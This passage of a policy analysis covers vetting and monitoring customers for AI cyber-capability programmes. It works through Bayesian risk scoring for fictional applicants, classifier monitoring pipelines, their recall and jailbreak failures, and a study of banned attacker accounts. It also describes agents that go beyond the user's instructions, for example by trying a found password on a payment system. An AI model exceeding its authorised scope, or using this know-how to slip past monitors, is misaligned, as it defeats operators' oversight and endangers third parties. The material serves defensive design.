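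The Nighthawk leak is especially relevant to the bank example. MDSec's *Nighthawk 0.3.4* (2025) reports that the company found someone offering the software for sale in December 2024 and bought a copy to examine. Hidden marks in the copy identified the customer as the internal red team of a large US financial company, the kind of organisation that vetting favours. MDSec cancelled the customer's licences and helped security companies detect the leaked version, but never learned how the leak happened. It concluded that strict vetting and hidden marks deter misuse but "can't prevent accidental or intentional disclosure".

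A seller has little control over a copy that runs without its permission. Brute Ratel's developer could revoke a malicious customer's licence, but SANS explains that a Russian-speaking group removed the licence check from a copy in 2022. Microsoft reports that attackers used an unauthorised copy of Cobalt Strike against Ireland's health service in 2021, and that hackers later tried to infect about 1.5 million devices with such copies over two years. Fortra, Microsoft and a health-sector security group began a joint crackdown in 2023. The number of unauthorised copies in use fell by 80% over the following two years, according to Fortra's figures in The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*.

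Vetting may still be useful despite these failures, because nobody knows how many hostile buyers it turned away. But the failures show that sellers also need a way to respond when vetting fails. After the leak, MDSec redesigned Nighthawk so that it must contact MDSec's servers before it starts, and tied each licence to particular hardware. AI companies already have much of this control, because they can close a leaked account the same day.

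However, the exploits already written would remain usable. If the testing firm kept hundreds of them on a poorly protected server, an intruder could take them without signing in to the AI company's service. Anthropic's list of required controls covers accounts, devices and networks, but not how a customer must store finished exploits or how long it may keep them. An AI company could require customers to encrypt exploits, limit access to the testers who need them, and delete them when the client no longer needs them to check its repairs.

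## Reaching a risk rating for the two customers

The AI company now has to turn what it has learned about each customer into a rating and a decision. Banks record their assessment of each customer in a customer risk profile. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the FFIEC's guidance for examiners of US banks, says that the profile should take account of all relevant information about a customer, and that no single indicator necessarily makes the customer high or low risk. The profile should also give the bank a baseline of normal activity, so that staff can recognise a payment that doesn't fit.

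### Two completed profiles

Both companies in this table are fictional. The state-linked group appears as the "unknown firm" because the reviewer does not know who is behind it.

| | Testing firm | Unknown firm |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Registered eight years ago. The reviewer called the number in the business register, and a director confirmed the application. | Registered five months ago. The director's passport and selfie passed. |
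| Owners | Two founders with 50% each, neither on a sanctions list | A holding company whose owners the reviewer could not trace |
| Purpose | A four-week penetration test of the bank's online banking website and login server | "Security testing for financial institutions" |
| Authorization | The bank's official confirmed the firm, systems, dates and use of an AI model | A letter with the client's name blacked out. The firm will not name a contact. |
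| Record | CREST accreditation, which CREST confirmed, and good references from two past clients | Two certified testers and one recent CVE credit, but no client reference |
| Controls | Phishing-resistant sign-in, company laptops and encrypted storage for exploits. An auditor checked them ten months ago. | The firm attests to every required control but offers no proof |
| Location | Office, staff and sign-ins all in the Netherlands | Registered in the Netherlands, but signs in through internet addresses that researchers tied to a known hacking campaign |
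| Access sought | Exploit development for four testers, and approval for client work | Exploit development for ten testers |
| Expected activity | Reading the bank's code, writing exploits for the listed systems and attacking passwords on test accounts, from 11 January to 5 February 2027 | The firm's statement is too vague to predict any |
| Gaps | No evidence that the firm deletes old exploits | Owners, client, permission and where the testers work |
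| Rating | Medium: little sign of hostile intent, but dangerous work | High |
| Decision | Approve | Refuse at every level |
| Review date | 5 February 2027, or sooner if the systems, testers or owners change | When the firm offers new evidence |

The unknown firm has the evidence Anthropic lists for Red Team Access, because a testing firm needs only one recent CVE credit. A reviewer working through a checklist might therefore approve it. The profile also includes the firm's untraceable owners and suspicious internet addresses, which matter far more than the credit.

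The testing firm gets a medium rating despite strong evidence in its favour. The rating covers both the chance that a customer is hostile and the harm that could follow, and a thief who stole this firm's exploits could do a lot of damage. An AI company could use other categories, as banks do. FFIEC doesn't prescribe any, but wants a bank's procedures to name who may change a customer's profile. AI companies could sensibly do the same, so that sales staff cannot lower a large customer's rating.

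For most corporate customers, US banks must also identify anyone who owns at least 25% of the company, whatever its risk rating. An AI company that followed the same rule would have had to ask who owned the holding company before it looked at anything else.

### Why most rejected applicants are honest

A reviewer needs to know the base rate, the share of applicants who are hostile, before deciding what a failed check means. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 customers apply for access and 100 of them are hostile. Suppose also that the company's checks pass 95% of the legitimate applicants and 10% of the hostile ones.

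| | Legitimate | Hostile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Approved | 9,405 | 10 | 9,415 |
| Rejected | 495 | 90 | 585 |

The checks stop nine in ten hostile applicants, but about 85% of the rejected applicants are legitimate (495 of 585). Legitimate applicants far outnumber hostile ones, so mistakenly rejecting a small share of them still produces more rejections than stopping most of the hostile ones.

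Agencies that screen employees for spies have the same problem. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) analyzed a hypothetical lie detector test more accurate than any real one was likely to be. Among 10,000 employees including 10 spies, 95–99.5% of those who failed would be innocent, depending on how strict the test was. Among 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 83–98% of those who failed would be guilty. The council found that the base rate affected the balance of errors much more than the test's accuracy did.

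A second look at the 585 rejected applicants is still worthwhile. About 15% of them are hostile, compared with 1% of all applicants, so a reviewer is much more likely to find an attacker in an hour spent on this group.

Now suppose that hostile applicants learn what reviewers look for and 60% of them pass. The company lets in 60 attackers instead of 10, but its rejections fall only from 585 to 535, which could easily look like ordinary variation. A company that judged its checks by the number of rejections might not notice the increase in attackers. The National Research Council warned of a related danger, that trusting an imperfect test too much could lead an agency to relax its other security.

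Nobody has published the real base rate for cyber access, and the 1% here is a guess. For spies, the National Research Council suggested starting with the 139 known American cases from 1940 to 1994, then adding estimates of the cases that agencies had kept secret or never detected. An AI company could similarly count the approved customers it later found to be hostile and add an estimate for those it missed. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September. At the rate for the approved group in the table, only about two of them would be hostile.

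### How each piece of evidence changes the odds

A likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change the reviewer's mind:

likelihood ratio = chance of seeing the evidence if the applicant is hostile ÷ chance of seeing it if the applicant is legitimate

Evidence makes hostility more likely if its ratio is above 1 and less likely if its ratio is below 1. Suppose a reviewer could confirm accreditation for 60% of legitimate testing firms and 3% of hostile applicants. Confirmed accreditation would then have a ratio of 1/20 (3 ÷ 60). If a bank would confirm the test for 75% of legitimate firms and 1.5% of hostile applicants, its confirmation would have a ratio of 1/50.

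The reviewer starts with the odds from the base rate, which are 1 to 99 that an applicant is hostile, and multiplies them by each ratio. For the testing firm:

1/99 × 1/20 × 1/50 = 1/99,000

The odds that the firm is hostile are now 1 to 99,000. For the unknown firm, suppose that reviewers fail to trace the owners of 50% of hostile applicants and 10% of legitimate ones, a ratio of 5. Suppose also that 20% of hostile applicants but only 0.1% of legitimate ones use internet addresses tied to a known campaign, a ratio of 200. Then:

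1/99 × 5 × 200 = 1,000/99

The odds that the unknown firm is hostile are about 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%. Taking its two certified testers into account lowers this only to 87%, using the earlier illustrative ratio for certificates.

Missing evidence also changes the odds. On the same figures, 25% of legitimate firms and 98.5% of hostile applicants would fail to get the bank's confirmation, so a failure would multiply the odds of hostility by about four (98.5 ÷ 25). It should not count as proof of hostility, because some legitimate clients do insist on secrecy.

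Writing "91%" in a profile may give a false impression of precision. US intelligence analysts use words tied to ranges, as set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. A probability of 80–95% is "very likely", and 95–99% is "almost certain". The standards also separate the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment, and forbid putting both in one sentence. A reviewer could write: "The firm is very likely hostile. Confidence is low, because most of this estimate depends on one match with a list of internet addresses." If the list turns out to be wrong, readers will know which judgment to change.

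### When several proofs share one source

Multiplying works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. *Honey authenticity*, a paper on laboratory tests for fake honey, gives the example of three findings that each have a ratio of 5. They combine to a ratio of 125 if they are independent, but that figure may be much too high if one result influences another. As a cautious remedy, the paper suggests assuming that two suspect findings are strongly correlated and counting only one of them.

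The odds of 1 to 99,000 for the testing firm may be too favorable, because the accreditation and the bank's confirmation both depend on the applicant really being the firm. Suppose the state-linked group breaks into an employee's mailbox at a real testing firm and applies in the firm's name. CREST will confirm the accreditation and the bank will confirm the test, because both are genuine. If every hostile applicant who gets a bank's confirmation does so this way, all of them will have accreditation too. So will nearly all the honest applicants, because banks mostly hire accredited firms. Once the bank has confirmed the test, the reviewer then learns almost nothing from accreditation, and the odds are only 1 to 4,950.

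The reviewer's call to the director is valuable because it takes a few minutes and tests the assumption that the other proofs share.

Evidence can overlap even when it comes from different people. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014), a paper on combining reports about whom to trust, calls this double counting and defines it by the evidence on which the reports are based. For example, a reviewer may trust two client references because the same consultant vouched for both clients. If the consultant is dishonest, the reviewer has no good reason to trust either reference.

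Shared weaknesses also make a series of checks less effective than it looks. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes how, when two tests tend to agree, the follow-up test detects a smaller share of the infections that the first test missed. Similarly, an attacker with a genuine passport in a false name will pass the document check and may then use it to register a company. A company register search that would catch half of all hostile applicants might catch hardly any of those who passed the document check.

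The evidence against the unknown firm could also overlap, since a group that hides its owners is probably more likely to hide its internet connection. If the reviewer counts only the internet addresses, the odds that the firm is hostile are 200 to 99, which lowers the probability from 91% to 67%.

### How much risk the company should accept

Even the testing firm might be hostile, so the company needs a rule for how much risk to accept. Doctors face a similar choice when they aren't sure a patient has a disease. *Decision curve analysis revisited* explains that they should treat the patient only if the expected benefit is greater than the expected harm.

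For an AI company, let p be the probability that the applicant is hostile, B the benefit of approving a legitimate customer and H the harm of approving a hostile one. Approval is worthwhile if:

(1 − p) × B > p × H

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × H gives:

p ÷ (1 − p) < B ÷ H

The left side is the odds that the applicant is hostile. The company should approve the applicant only if those odds are below the benefit divided by the harm.

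Suppose one hostile customer with exploit access does 1,000 times as much harm as one legitimate customer does good. The programme is then worthwhile only if the odds that an approved customer is hostile are below 1 to 1,000. The approved group in the earlier table narrowly fails this test, with odds of about 1 to 940. Its 9,405 legitimate customers bring 9,405 units of benefit, while its 10 hostile customers do 10,000 units of harm. If the checks had stopped one more attacker, the benefit would have exceeded the harm. With 60 attackers in the group, the harm would be more than six times the benefit.

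The company could improve the result without better checks, because the group average hides large differences between customers. Suppose that 500 of the approved customers have thin evidence and that six of the 10 attackers are among them. That subgroup has six attackers to 494 other customers, or about 1 to 82, and fails the rule badly. The remaining approved customers include four attackers to 8,911 others, or about 1 to 2,228, and pass easily. The company should apply the rule to each applicant and either ask those 500 for more evidence or offer them less dangerous access.

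The acceptable odds that a customer is hostile depend on how dangerous the access is. If a hostile customer with Defense Access could do only 100 times as much harm as a legitimate one does good, the odds would have to be below 1 to 100. The original 10,000 applicants, with odds of 1 to 99, would almost meet that limit without any checks. For a capability that could disrupt a whole payment system, a limit of 1 to 10,000 might be more suitable.

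No company can measure B and H accurately. H should include only the extra harm that access makes possible, which is smaller if the attacker could get the same exploit from another model. B is also smaller if a legitimate customer could do the work elsewhere. But even if a company refuses to choose a ratio of H to B, its decisions imply one. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. Likewise, a company that approves exploit developers who it thinks have a 5% chance of being hostile is treating an attack as at most 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

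The rule also puts the burden of proof on the applicant. Everyone starts at 1 to 99, which is far too risky for exploit development at a ratio of 1 to 1,000. An applicant can therefore fail even if the company finds nothing wrong. The company should make that clear in its refusal by writing "we could not confirm your client" rather than "we consider you a threat", which would usually be inaccurate.

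### A state's record and an applicant's own

BlueDot's North Korean example combines two kinds of evidence. North Korea's record of cyberattacks is evidence about the state, but the reviewer also needs some reason to think a particular applicant works for it.

Location can be part of that reason. North Korea tightly controls who can use the internet, so very few independent researchers could apply from there, and location would be strong evidence. In a country with thousands of independent researchers and a few state hacking teams, location would be much weaker evidence. Suppose 20% of hostile applicants and 4% of legitimate ones apply from one country. Applying from that country then has a ratio of 5 and raises the probability of hostility from 1% to about 5%.

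A careless reviewer could easily count that fact several times. An applicant from the country will probably have a local passport, a local employer and local sign-ins, all of which show only that the applicant lives there. If the reviewer gives each a ratio of 5 and multiplies them, the estimated probability that an honest applicant is an attacker jumps to 56%.

Location also stops being useful if attackers hide it. In April 2026, the US signals intelligence agency, the NSA (2026), warned along with British, Australian and other agencies that several China-linked groups use networks of hacked devices to disguise where attacks come from. If only 4% of hostile applicants appeared to come from the country, the ratio would fall to 1 and location would not help the reviewer tell hostile applicants from honest ones. The unknown firm is registered in the Netherlands, so it would pass a country check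 that an honest researcher elsewhere might fail.

Bank regulators have reached a similar view. Ropes & Gray's *FinCEN Responds to FAQs Regarding Customer Due Diligence Requirements* explains that the US Treasury's financial crime agency does not expect institutions to rate customers as high risk merely because a government publication discusses their country. Country should affect how closely a reviewer looks at an applicant, but the applicant's own links to a state should affect the rating much more. Those links can come through its owners, funding, staff or the systems it uses. The law may also restrict access by nationality, whatever the risk rating.

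### How certain attribution has to be

Linking an applicant to a known hacking group is a form of attribution, which means working out who is responsible for a cyber operation. The ratio of 200 for the unknown firm's internet addresses depends on how good that attribution is.

The National Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026), the British-led advisory that NSA joined, describes a widespread shift towards such networks. According to The Washington Times (2026), the agencies believe that most China-linked hackers use several of them, that operators update the networks frequently, and that multiple groups share them. A match may therefore identify the network but not the group. The match could even be innocent, because the devices belong to ordinary people and businesses who may not know they have been hacked. An address could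 also have left the network months before the firm applied.

Suppose these problems cause 1% of legitimate applicants to match, ten times as many as before. The ratio falls from 200 to 20, and combined with the untraceable owners, this gives odds of 100 to 99, or a probability of about 50%. The reviewer should therefore ask when researchers saw the address in use and how many groups used it.

Government statements may not answer these questions. *Official public political attribution of cyber operations*, a study by the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, found that only some official attributions mention evidence or give a probability. A reviewer who reads that a government "attributes" a campaign to a state often cannot tell whether officials were 60% or 99% sure.

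The AI company does not need certainty to refuse. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin (2016) argued that the relevant type of attribution depends on what the decision-maker wants to do. At a ratio of 1 to 1,000, a 50% chance of hostility is hundreds of times too high for exploit access. The company also need not decide whether the applicant works for a state, a criminal gang or both, since it would refuse all of them.

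Accusing the firm publicly would require much stronger evidence. If a false accusation is nine times as harmful as a correct one is useful, the probability that the firm is hostile has to exceed 90%. The original estimate of 91% is barely above that threshold, and the estimate of 50% is well below it. The company could refuse the unknown firm on this evidence, but should be very reluctant to name it as a front for a particular government.

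### Approving the testing firm

Even on the cautious estimate of 1 to 4,950, the testing firm is well below the limit of 1 to 1,000 for exploit development. At Anthropic, it needs Red Team Access and then approval for client work as a managed service. If it applied on 7 December and Anthropic met both target times, the firm would have its approvals by about 28 December, two weeks before the test. Red Team reviews currently take longer than the target, so the firm should warn the bank that the AI-assisted part may start late.

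At OpenAI, ordinary Daybreak approval would probably not cover the test, since it excludes security services for outside customers. The firm's route is the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which OpenAI expanded in August (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). According to a press release in the trade publication Pipeline, approved partners can use the models in client engagements, including penetration tests and red teaming, with either Blue or Red access. The firm needs Red access to develop exploits.

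Approval should come with conditions that match the profile. Only the four named testers should have access. If an AI agent acts on the bank's systems, the firm should use technical limits as well as written instructions. OpenAI advises customers to specify which systems and actions they have authorised, enforce those limits through the agent's permissions, and use a review mode that checks actions needing higher permissions before they happen. The firm should also agree a date for deleting the exploits, the only thing missing from its profile.

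### A test that reaches interbank transfers

Suppose that in the second week a tester finds a password on the login server that also opens the system the bank uses to send money to other banks. The original permission excludes payment systems, so the tester has to stop and call the bank. The bank is alarmed and asks the firm to test the transfer system too.

The bank's agreement may not be enough, because the firm needs permission from whoever has authority over each part of the transfer network. The bank probably controls its own connection, but another organisation may run the network itself, and an attack could affect every bank that uses it.

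The transfer test also needs Specialized Access from Anthropic. The review for that access has no target date and would probably take longer than a four-week test, so the firm should complete the website test under its existing approval and schedule the transfer test separately.

At a ratio of 1 to 10,000, the evidence that was enough for the website may no longer be enough, because odds of 1 to 99,000 would pass but the cautious estimate of 1 to 4,950 would not. The best additional evidence would come from someone independent of both the bank and the firm. If the reviewer contacted the network's operator independently and its confirmation had a ratio of 1/50, the cautious estimate would fall to about 1 to 250,000.

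Anthropic advises organisations to keep each level of access in its own workspace and to give Specialized Access only to the small group whose work Red Team Access still blocks. The firm might put two of its four testers in the new workspace.

OpenAI has no separate level for critical targets. If the firm already has Red access through the partner programme, OpenAI's published rules require explicit authorization for the transfer system but no new level of approval. A reviewer would have to notice the change of target and reassess the firm, so an accurate profile matters more at OpenAI than at Anthropic.

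### Refusing the unknown firm

The unknown firm fails at every level. Even if the company counts only the suspicious internet addresses and uses the weaker ratio of 20, the odds of hostility are 20 to 99, or about 1 to 5, far above the limit of 1 to 100 for Defense Access. An applicant that fails the checks for a higher level should get a lower level only if it passes that level's own checks.

The company should keep the profile after refusing. If the firm applies again with different owners, a different client or a different story, a new reviewer who saw only the revised application might not notice the changes, which an honest firm can explain.

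The refusal should also tell the firm what it could do next, without revealing how the company recognised the internet addresses. Suppose the firm shows convincingly that a hacked office router caused the match, and the bank confirms that it ordered a test. If the owners are still untraceable, the odds are 5 to 4,950, or 1 to 990, which is just above the limit for exploit development. If the firm also identifies its owners and they raise no concern, the odds fall to 1 to 4,950 and the firm passes. A state-linked group would find it hard to do all three, but an honest, badly organised firm could probably do them in a few weeks.

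### An honest researcher in a high-risk country

One hypothetical customer is an independent researcher who lives in a country that has active state hacking teams and where the AI company offers its models. She has reported flaws for six years and wants help confirming vulnerabilities in open-source software.

Her country has a ratio of 5, so she starts at 5 to 99. Suppose several software makers confirm that she gave them time to fix the flaws. Their confirmation has a ratio of 1/10. A bug bounty platform that has paid her for years also vouches for her, and its reference has a ratio of 1/10 too if its evidence is about different work. Together, these bring the odds to 5 to 9,900, or 1 to 1,980. She easily passes for Defense Access, and would pass even if the reviewer counted only one of the two references.

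A serious objection to approving her is that, although her record shows she is honest, her government could order her to hand over her account or use it on the state's behalf. Anthropic gives the same reason for restricting companies from certain countries. Good references don't reduce this risk, and a physical security key offers little protection if the police can demand it.

The objection is a better reason to limit her access than to refuse it. The lowest level of access gives a government little that it could not get elsewhere, and the company can check her use against her specific defensive purpose. The company should review her profile more often than that of a similar researcher in another country. The objection would be stronger for exploit development, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI normally offers that to individuals in any country.

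### A new firm with perfect papers

Three testers left a large security company and started their own two months ago. They identify all the owners and provide certificates, insurance and a clear statement of intended use. A well-prepared front company could submit the same file.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines a similar problem for sellers of advanced chips. It rates thorough checks on a customer's owners and affiliations as moderately effective, and gives a low effectiveness rating to comparing the customer's stated use with its line of business. It notes that sophisticated buyers could set up or acquire a front company whose business would justify the purchase. Automated ownership searches can also fail if the underlying data is incomplete or old.

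Flawless documents are weak evidence of legitimacy because hostile applicants can produce them too. Suppose 95% of legitimate new firms and 80% of hostile ones could provide any given document. Five documents, even if they were independent, would reduce the odds of hostility only from 1:99 to about 1:234. Those odds are low enough for Defense Access but not for exploit development.

Confirmation from one client would be much stronger evidence. The firm has no accreditation, which multiplies its odds of hostility by about 2.4 on the earlier figures (97% of hostile applicants and 40% of legitimate firms lack it). If a bank confirms that it hired the firm, the odds fall to about 1 to 2,000, even if the reviewer ignores all five documents. The reviewer could also call the testers' former employer, using a number from an independent source, and ask whether they worked there and left on good terms.

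On this evidence, an AI company could reasonably approve exploit development for the one test that the bank has confirmed, and review the firm when the test ends. Anthropic's published rules are stricter. Without a recognised credential, the firm has to wait until its registration is a year old, and its three testers may run out of money before then. The delay keeps out attackers in a hurry, but a state-linked group can register a company and wait, or buy one that is already old enough.

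## Checking use against the profile after approval

Once the testing firm's approval takes effect, the model refuses its four testers far less often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with Astra, gives figures for Daybreak Blue, the lower level of access. It raised the share of requests that GPT-5.6 Sol would fulfill from 5% to 90% for proof-of-concept exploits (short demonstrations that a flaw is real) and from 8% to 66% for red-team work. Even this level allows a good deal of attack work, although Astra, tested with the same access, fully completed only 3.5% of a set of more advanced requests. The AI company can no longer count on refusals to stop a misused account, so it has to compare the customer's activity with what it expected from the profile.

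### Turning the profile into a baseline

A baseline is the profile's "expected activity" entry, written precisely enough that software can compare it with the account's requests. The baseline for the bank test might look like this.

| | Expected | Departure that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Four named testers, each with their own account | A fifth person, or one tester active in two places at once |
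| Systems | The online banking website and login server, at listed addresses | The live payment system, or any server outside the bank |
| Dates and hours | 11 January to 5 February 2027, mostly in Dutch working hours | Attacks on the login server in March, or a sudden move to night work |
| Volume | Up to about three times what the team used in its first week | Ten times as much, spread over many systems |
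| Techniques | Reading code, writing exploits for the listed systems, attacking passwords on test accounts | Attacking real customers' passwords, copying customer records in bulk, wiping the bank's logs |

The target is the most useful entry in the profile, because an honest tester has little reason to attack a server that belongs to someone else. Working hours are the least useful, since testers work late before a deadline. The number of requests is hard to interpret, because one tester who leaves an AI agent running overnight can send more than the whole team typed that day. The number of different systems an account attacks is a better measure, and in this test it should be very small.

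Weak signals produce many false alarms. If the company questioned a customer whenever its activity on a given day ranked among the most unusual 1%, and unusual days fell at random, an honest firm would have an 18% chance of being questioned at least once during the test's 20 working days (1 − 0.99²⁰). With 2,000 approved customers, about the number OpenAI reported in September, staff would send 20 questions a day. Late hours or high volume should therefore prompt a question only when something else is also unusual.

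The company should be careful about learning the baseline from recent use, because a patient attacker could add one unlisted server a week until attacks on strangers looked normal. The company can adjust the expected hours and volume to the customer's habits, but it should change the list of systems only when the customer updates its statement. For a sensitive target, the owner should also confirm the change.

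The provider should also look at the four accounts together. OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps into a harmful workflow across sessions, accounts, products and tools. For example, one tester might ask which software a payment supplier uses, another might ask about flaws in that software, and a third might request an exploit. OpenAI also lists stolen accounts and use outside the approved scope as risks among trusted customers.

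Sometimes the model departs from the baseline without any instruction from the customer. A tester might tell an agent to examine the login server, and the agent might find a password and try it on the payment system. OpenAI runs a separate monitor for this with Astra. The monitor checks the model's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding the user's instructions, and can pause or end the conversation. It runs while the agent is working, so harm can occur before it intervenes. Business customers can have its alerts sent to their own security staff, and the testing firm would be wise to do so, because its testers know the scope and can react within minutes.

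Both programmes already have parts of a baseline. OpenAI tells customers to stay within the approved scope and use only the organisation, workspace and project named in their approval. Anthropic limits its higher levels to the team named in the application. Neither company's published rules describe comparing each customer's targets, hours and volume with that customer's profile.

### How the automated checks work

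Software has to do most of the monitoring, because no staff could read every conversation. OpenAI described its process in the system card for the GPT-5.6 models:

1. A fast classifier checks whether each message concerns cybersecurity, or biological or chemical risks.
2. If it does, a slower model trained to reason about safety rules decides which category of threat, if any, the answer belongs to, and blocks high-risk answers.
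3. For higher-risk uses, further classifiers watch the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes. A suspicious pattern pauses the answer until a separate check decides whether to block it.
4. An account that reaches a risk threshold may go to a deeper automated review and, in some cases, to a person.

Anthropic's Fable 5, the public version of its Mythos 5 model, has a similar arrangement. SC Media reports that one stage screens the model's activations for signs of misuse, and a second classifier makes the final decision about anything the first stage flags.

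Classifiers are good at recognising what kind of work a request involves. That is enough to judge a request for ransomware, but not a request for help with a penetration test of a bank. Anthropic trains its classifiers to sort cyber requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. It puts exploit development, movement through a network and tests of payment systems in the high-risk group. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful cases in this group differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. A classifier cannot establish either from the conversation alone, but with access to the customer's profile it could at least check which systems the bank had agreed to have tested.

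Without that information, Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a "safety margin". A wider margin catches more attackers but also interrupts more honest customers.

### How often the checks are wrong

The clearest published figure is for recall, the share of harmful examples that a system flags. The GPT-5.6 card reports that OpenAI's monitoring had a recall of 80.6% for cybersecurity and 94.8% for biology. Within cybersecurity, recall was 74.9% for prompts alone and 79.8% for the model's answers alone. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult examples, including borderline ones from real use and others from its investigators, so the system may well do better on ordinary traffic. But these examples also most resemble a careful attacker's requests, and the system missed about one in five of them.

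An attack takes many requests, so the system has more than one chance to detect it. But an attacker who finds wording that works will use it again, so three harmful requests will all get through more often than the 0.7% (0.194³) expected if the system's misses were independent. Such wording is called a jailbreak, and the UK AI Security Institute found cyber jailbreaks that worked across many tasks in every round of its GPT-5.6 testing, often within hours. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and OpenAI's exact policy wording, which an ordinary attacker cannot. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks they reported, and the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

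OpenAI has since strengthened its models' own refusals. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four outside companies that tested Astra's safeguards found no jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

The GPT-5.6 card doesn't give a false-positive rate for the monitor, and without one nobody can tell how many of its flags are mistaken. The approved group in the previous section had 9,405 legitimate customers and 10 hostile ones. If the monitor flagged 80.6% of the hostile customers and only 1% of the legitimate ones, it would flag 8 hostile customers and 94 legitimate ones. If the company banned everyone flagged, 92% of the bans would be mistaken.

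Anthropic's figures measure interruptions more than accuracy. When Fable 5's safeguards detect risky cyber work, they can pass the conversation to a less capable model. The Hacker News (2026) reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions, and notes that the figure includes correct blocks, so it is an upper limit on disruption rather than a false-positive rate. One outside tester found that Fable 5 complied with no harmful single-message requests for cyberattacks, even when tested with 30 public jailbreak techniques. This result is encouraging, but real attacks seldom consist of a single message.

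Newer classifiers interrupt people less. According to the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic says the classifiers on that model trigger 85% less often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but says the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5. A classifier can trigger less often because it is more accurate or because its developer permits more. Anthropic made both changes when it began allowing everyone to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

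All these results come from safeguards on models for the general public. Approved customers have looser safeguards, which have failed at least once. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, which predates Anthropic's three levels, security researcher Helton (2026) reported getting prohibited output after being approved.

There is even less evidence about how accurate decisions about whole accounts are. OpenAI publishes no error rate for them in either card, and it describes account-level enforcement in both as "a coarse tool" that may affect valuable defensive work.

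### What 832 banned accounts had in common

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the largest public study of how attackers use an AI model. It draws on Anthropic's own records of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, summarised what each had done, and matched the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques. This produced 13,873 observations.

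They also gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score from 0 to 100. The score has three components:

- the threat profile of the person or group behind the account;
- how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for;
- the impact, whether observed or potential.

Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack fails if any one of them is missing. Anthropic adds its components because it wants to find cases that deserve attention even when a component is missing. For example, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent might accidentally produce an exploit that spreads by itself. The user has no hostile intent, so multiplication would give a score of zero despite the dangerous result. Multiplication would also give zero to someone who had built working malware but had no known victim yet. The drawback of adding is that the total does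 not predict whether an attack will succeed.

The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also saw more people, including some with little skill, asking for help with work inside a victim's network.

Technical skill and the number of techniques used, two traditional signs of a dangerous attacker, were weak indicators. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no straight-line relationship, technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score. Each accounts for only about 7–8% of the variation in scores (the square of the correlation). Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) adds that the least skilled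 attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The model can supply techniques that its user has never learned.

The stage of the attack was more informative. Malicious software was the most common request, from 560 accounts. Only 54 accounts used the model for lateral movement, which means moving from one hacked machine to others in the same network. Those 54 averaged a score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Guru and colleagues found no better marker of a high score. Part of the gap may come from the scoring method, since they list lateral movement among the activities with the highest risk weight.

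Even this marker is becoming less useful as more attackers ask for such help. The account with the highest risk score, 100 out of 100, belonged to a state-sponsored espionage campaign that manipulated Claude Code into attacking targets around the world. It used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts did. It stood out because its operators had built software around the model that let it carry out successive stages of the attack with little human help. Anthropic is developing ways to detect this kind of automation.

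### Why honest testers could score just as high

The study's main limitation is that it covers only accounts Anthropic had banned, so it shows how attackers differ from one another but not how they differ from legitimate testers, who use the same techniques. A red team with permission to imitate a real attack will move through the bank's network, collect passwords and try to avoid detection.

A company needs figures for legitimate customers to tell whether a request for help with lateral movement should raise or lower its suspicion. In the study, 6.5% of banned accounts used the model for this. If 1% of approved customers did so, the request would have a likelihood ratio of 6.5 and would make hostility more likely. If 20% did, which is plausible in a programme for red teams, the ratio would be about 0.3 and the request would make hostility slightly less likely.

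Adding the components makes the problem worse for testers. Suppose each component could contribute up to 33 points. The testing firm might get 3 for its threat profile, 28 for the model's contribution and 20 for the potential impact of an exploit against a bank. Its total of 51 would be above the average for the banned accounts. The score is useful for deciding which accounts an investigator should read first, but it would be a poor reason to ban an approved customer.

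Anthropic could fill much of this gap by scoring a sample of its approved customers the same way and publishing the results. It has already expanded its classifiers to catch the techniques associated with high scores, so it needs to know how often those classifiers flag red teams. For now, a departure from the baseline is better evidence of misuse than the technique itself. In this test, the baseline includes moving from the bank's website to its login server but never to another bank's server.

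### Keeping the prompts and answers

A company can compare use with a baseline only if it keeps some record of the use. A single request for a list of servers may look harmless until a reviewer reads it beside the previous day's requests. When requests reach OpenAI's monitor for straying agents with nothing to link them to a conversation, OpenAI can still check each one, but it cannot reconstruct the sequence or automatically pause the work. Records also help a company find out which exploits a thief obtained in a leak.

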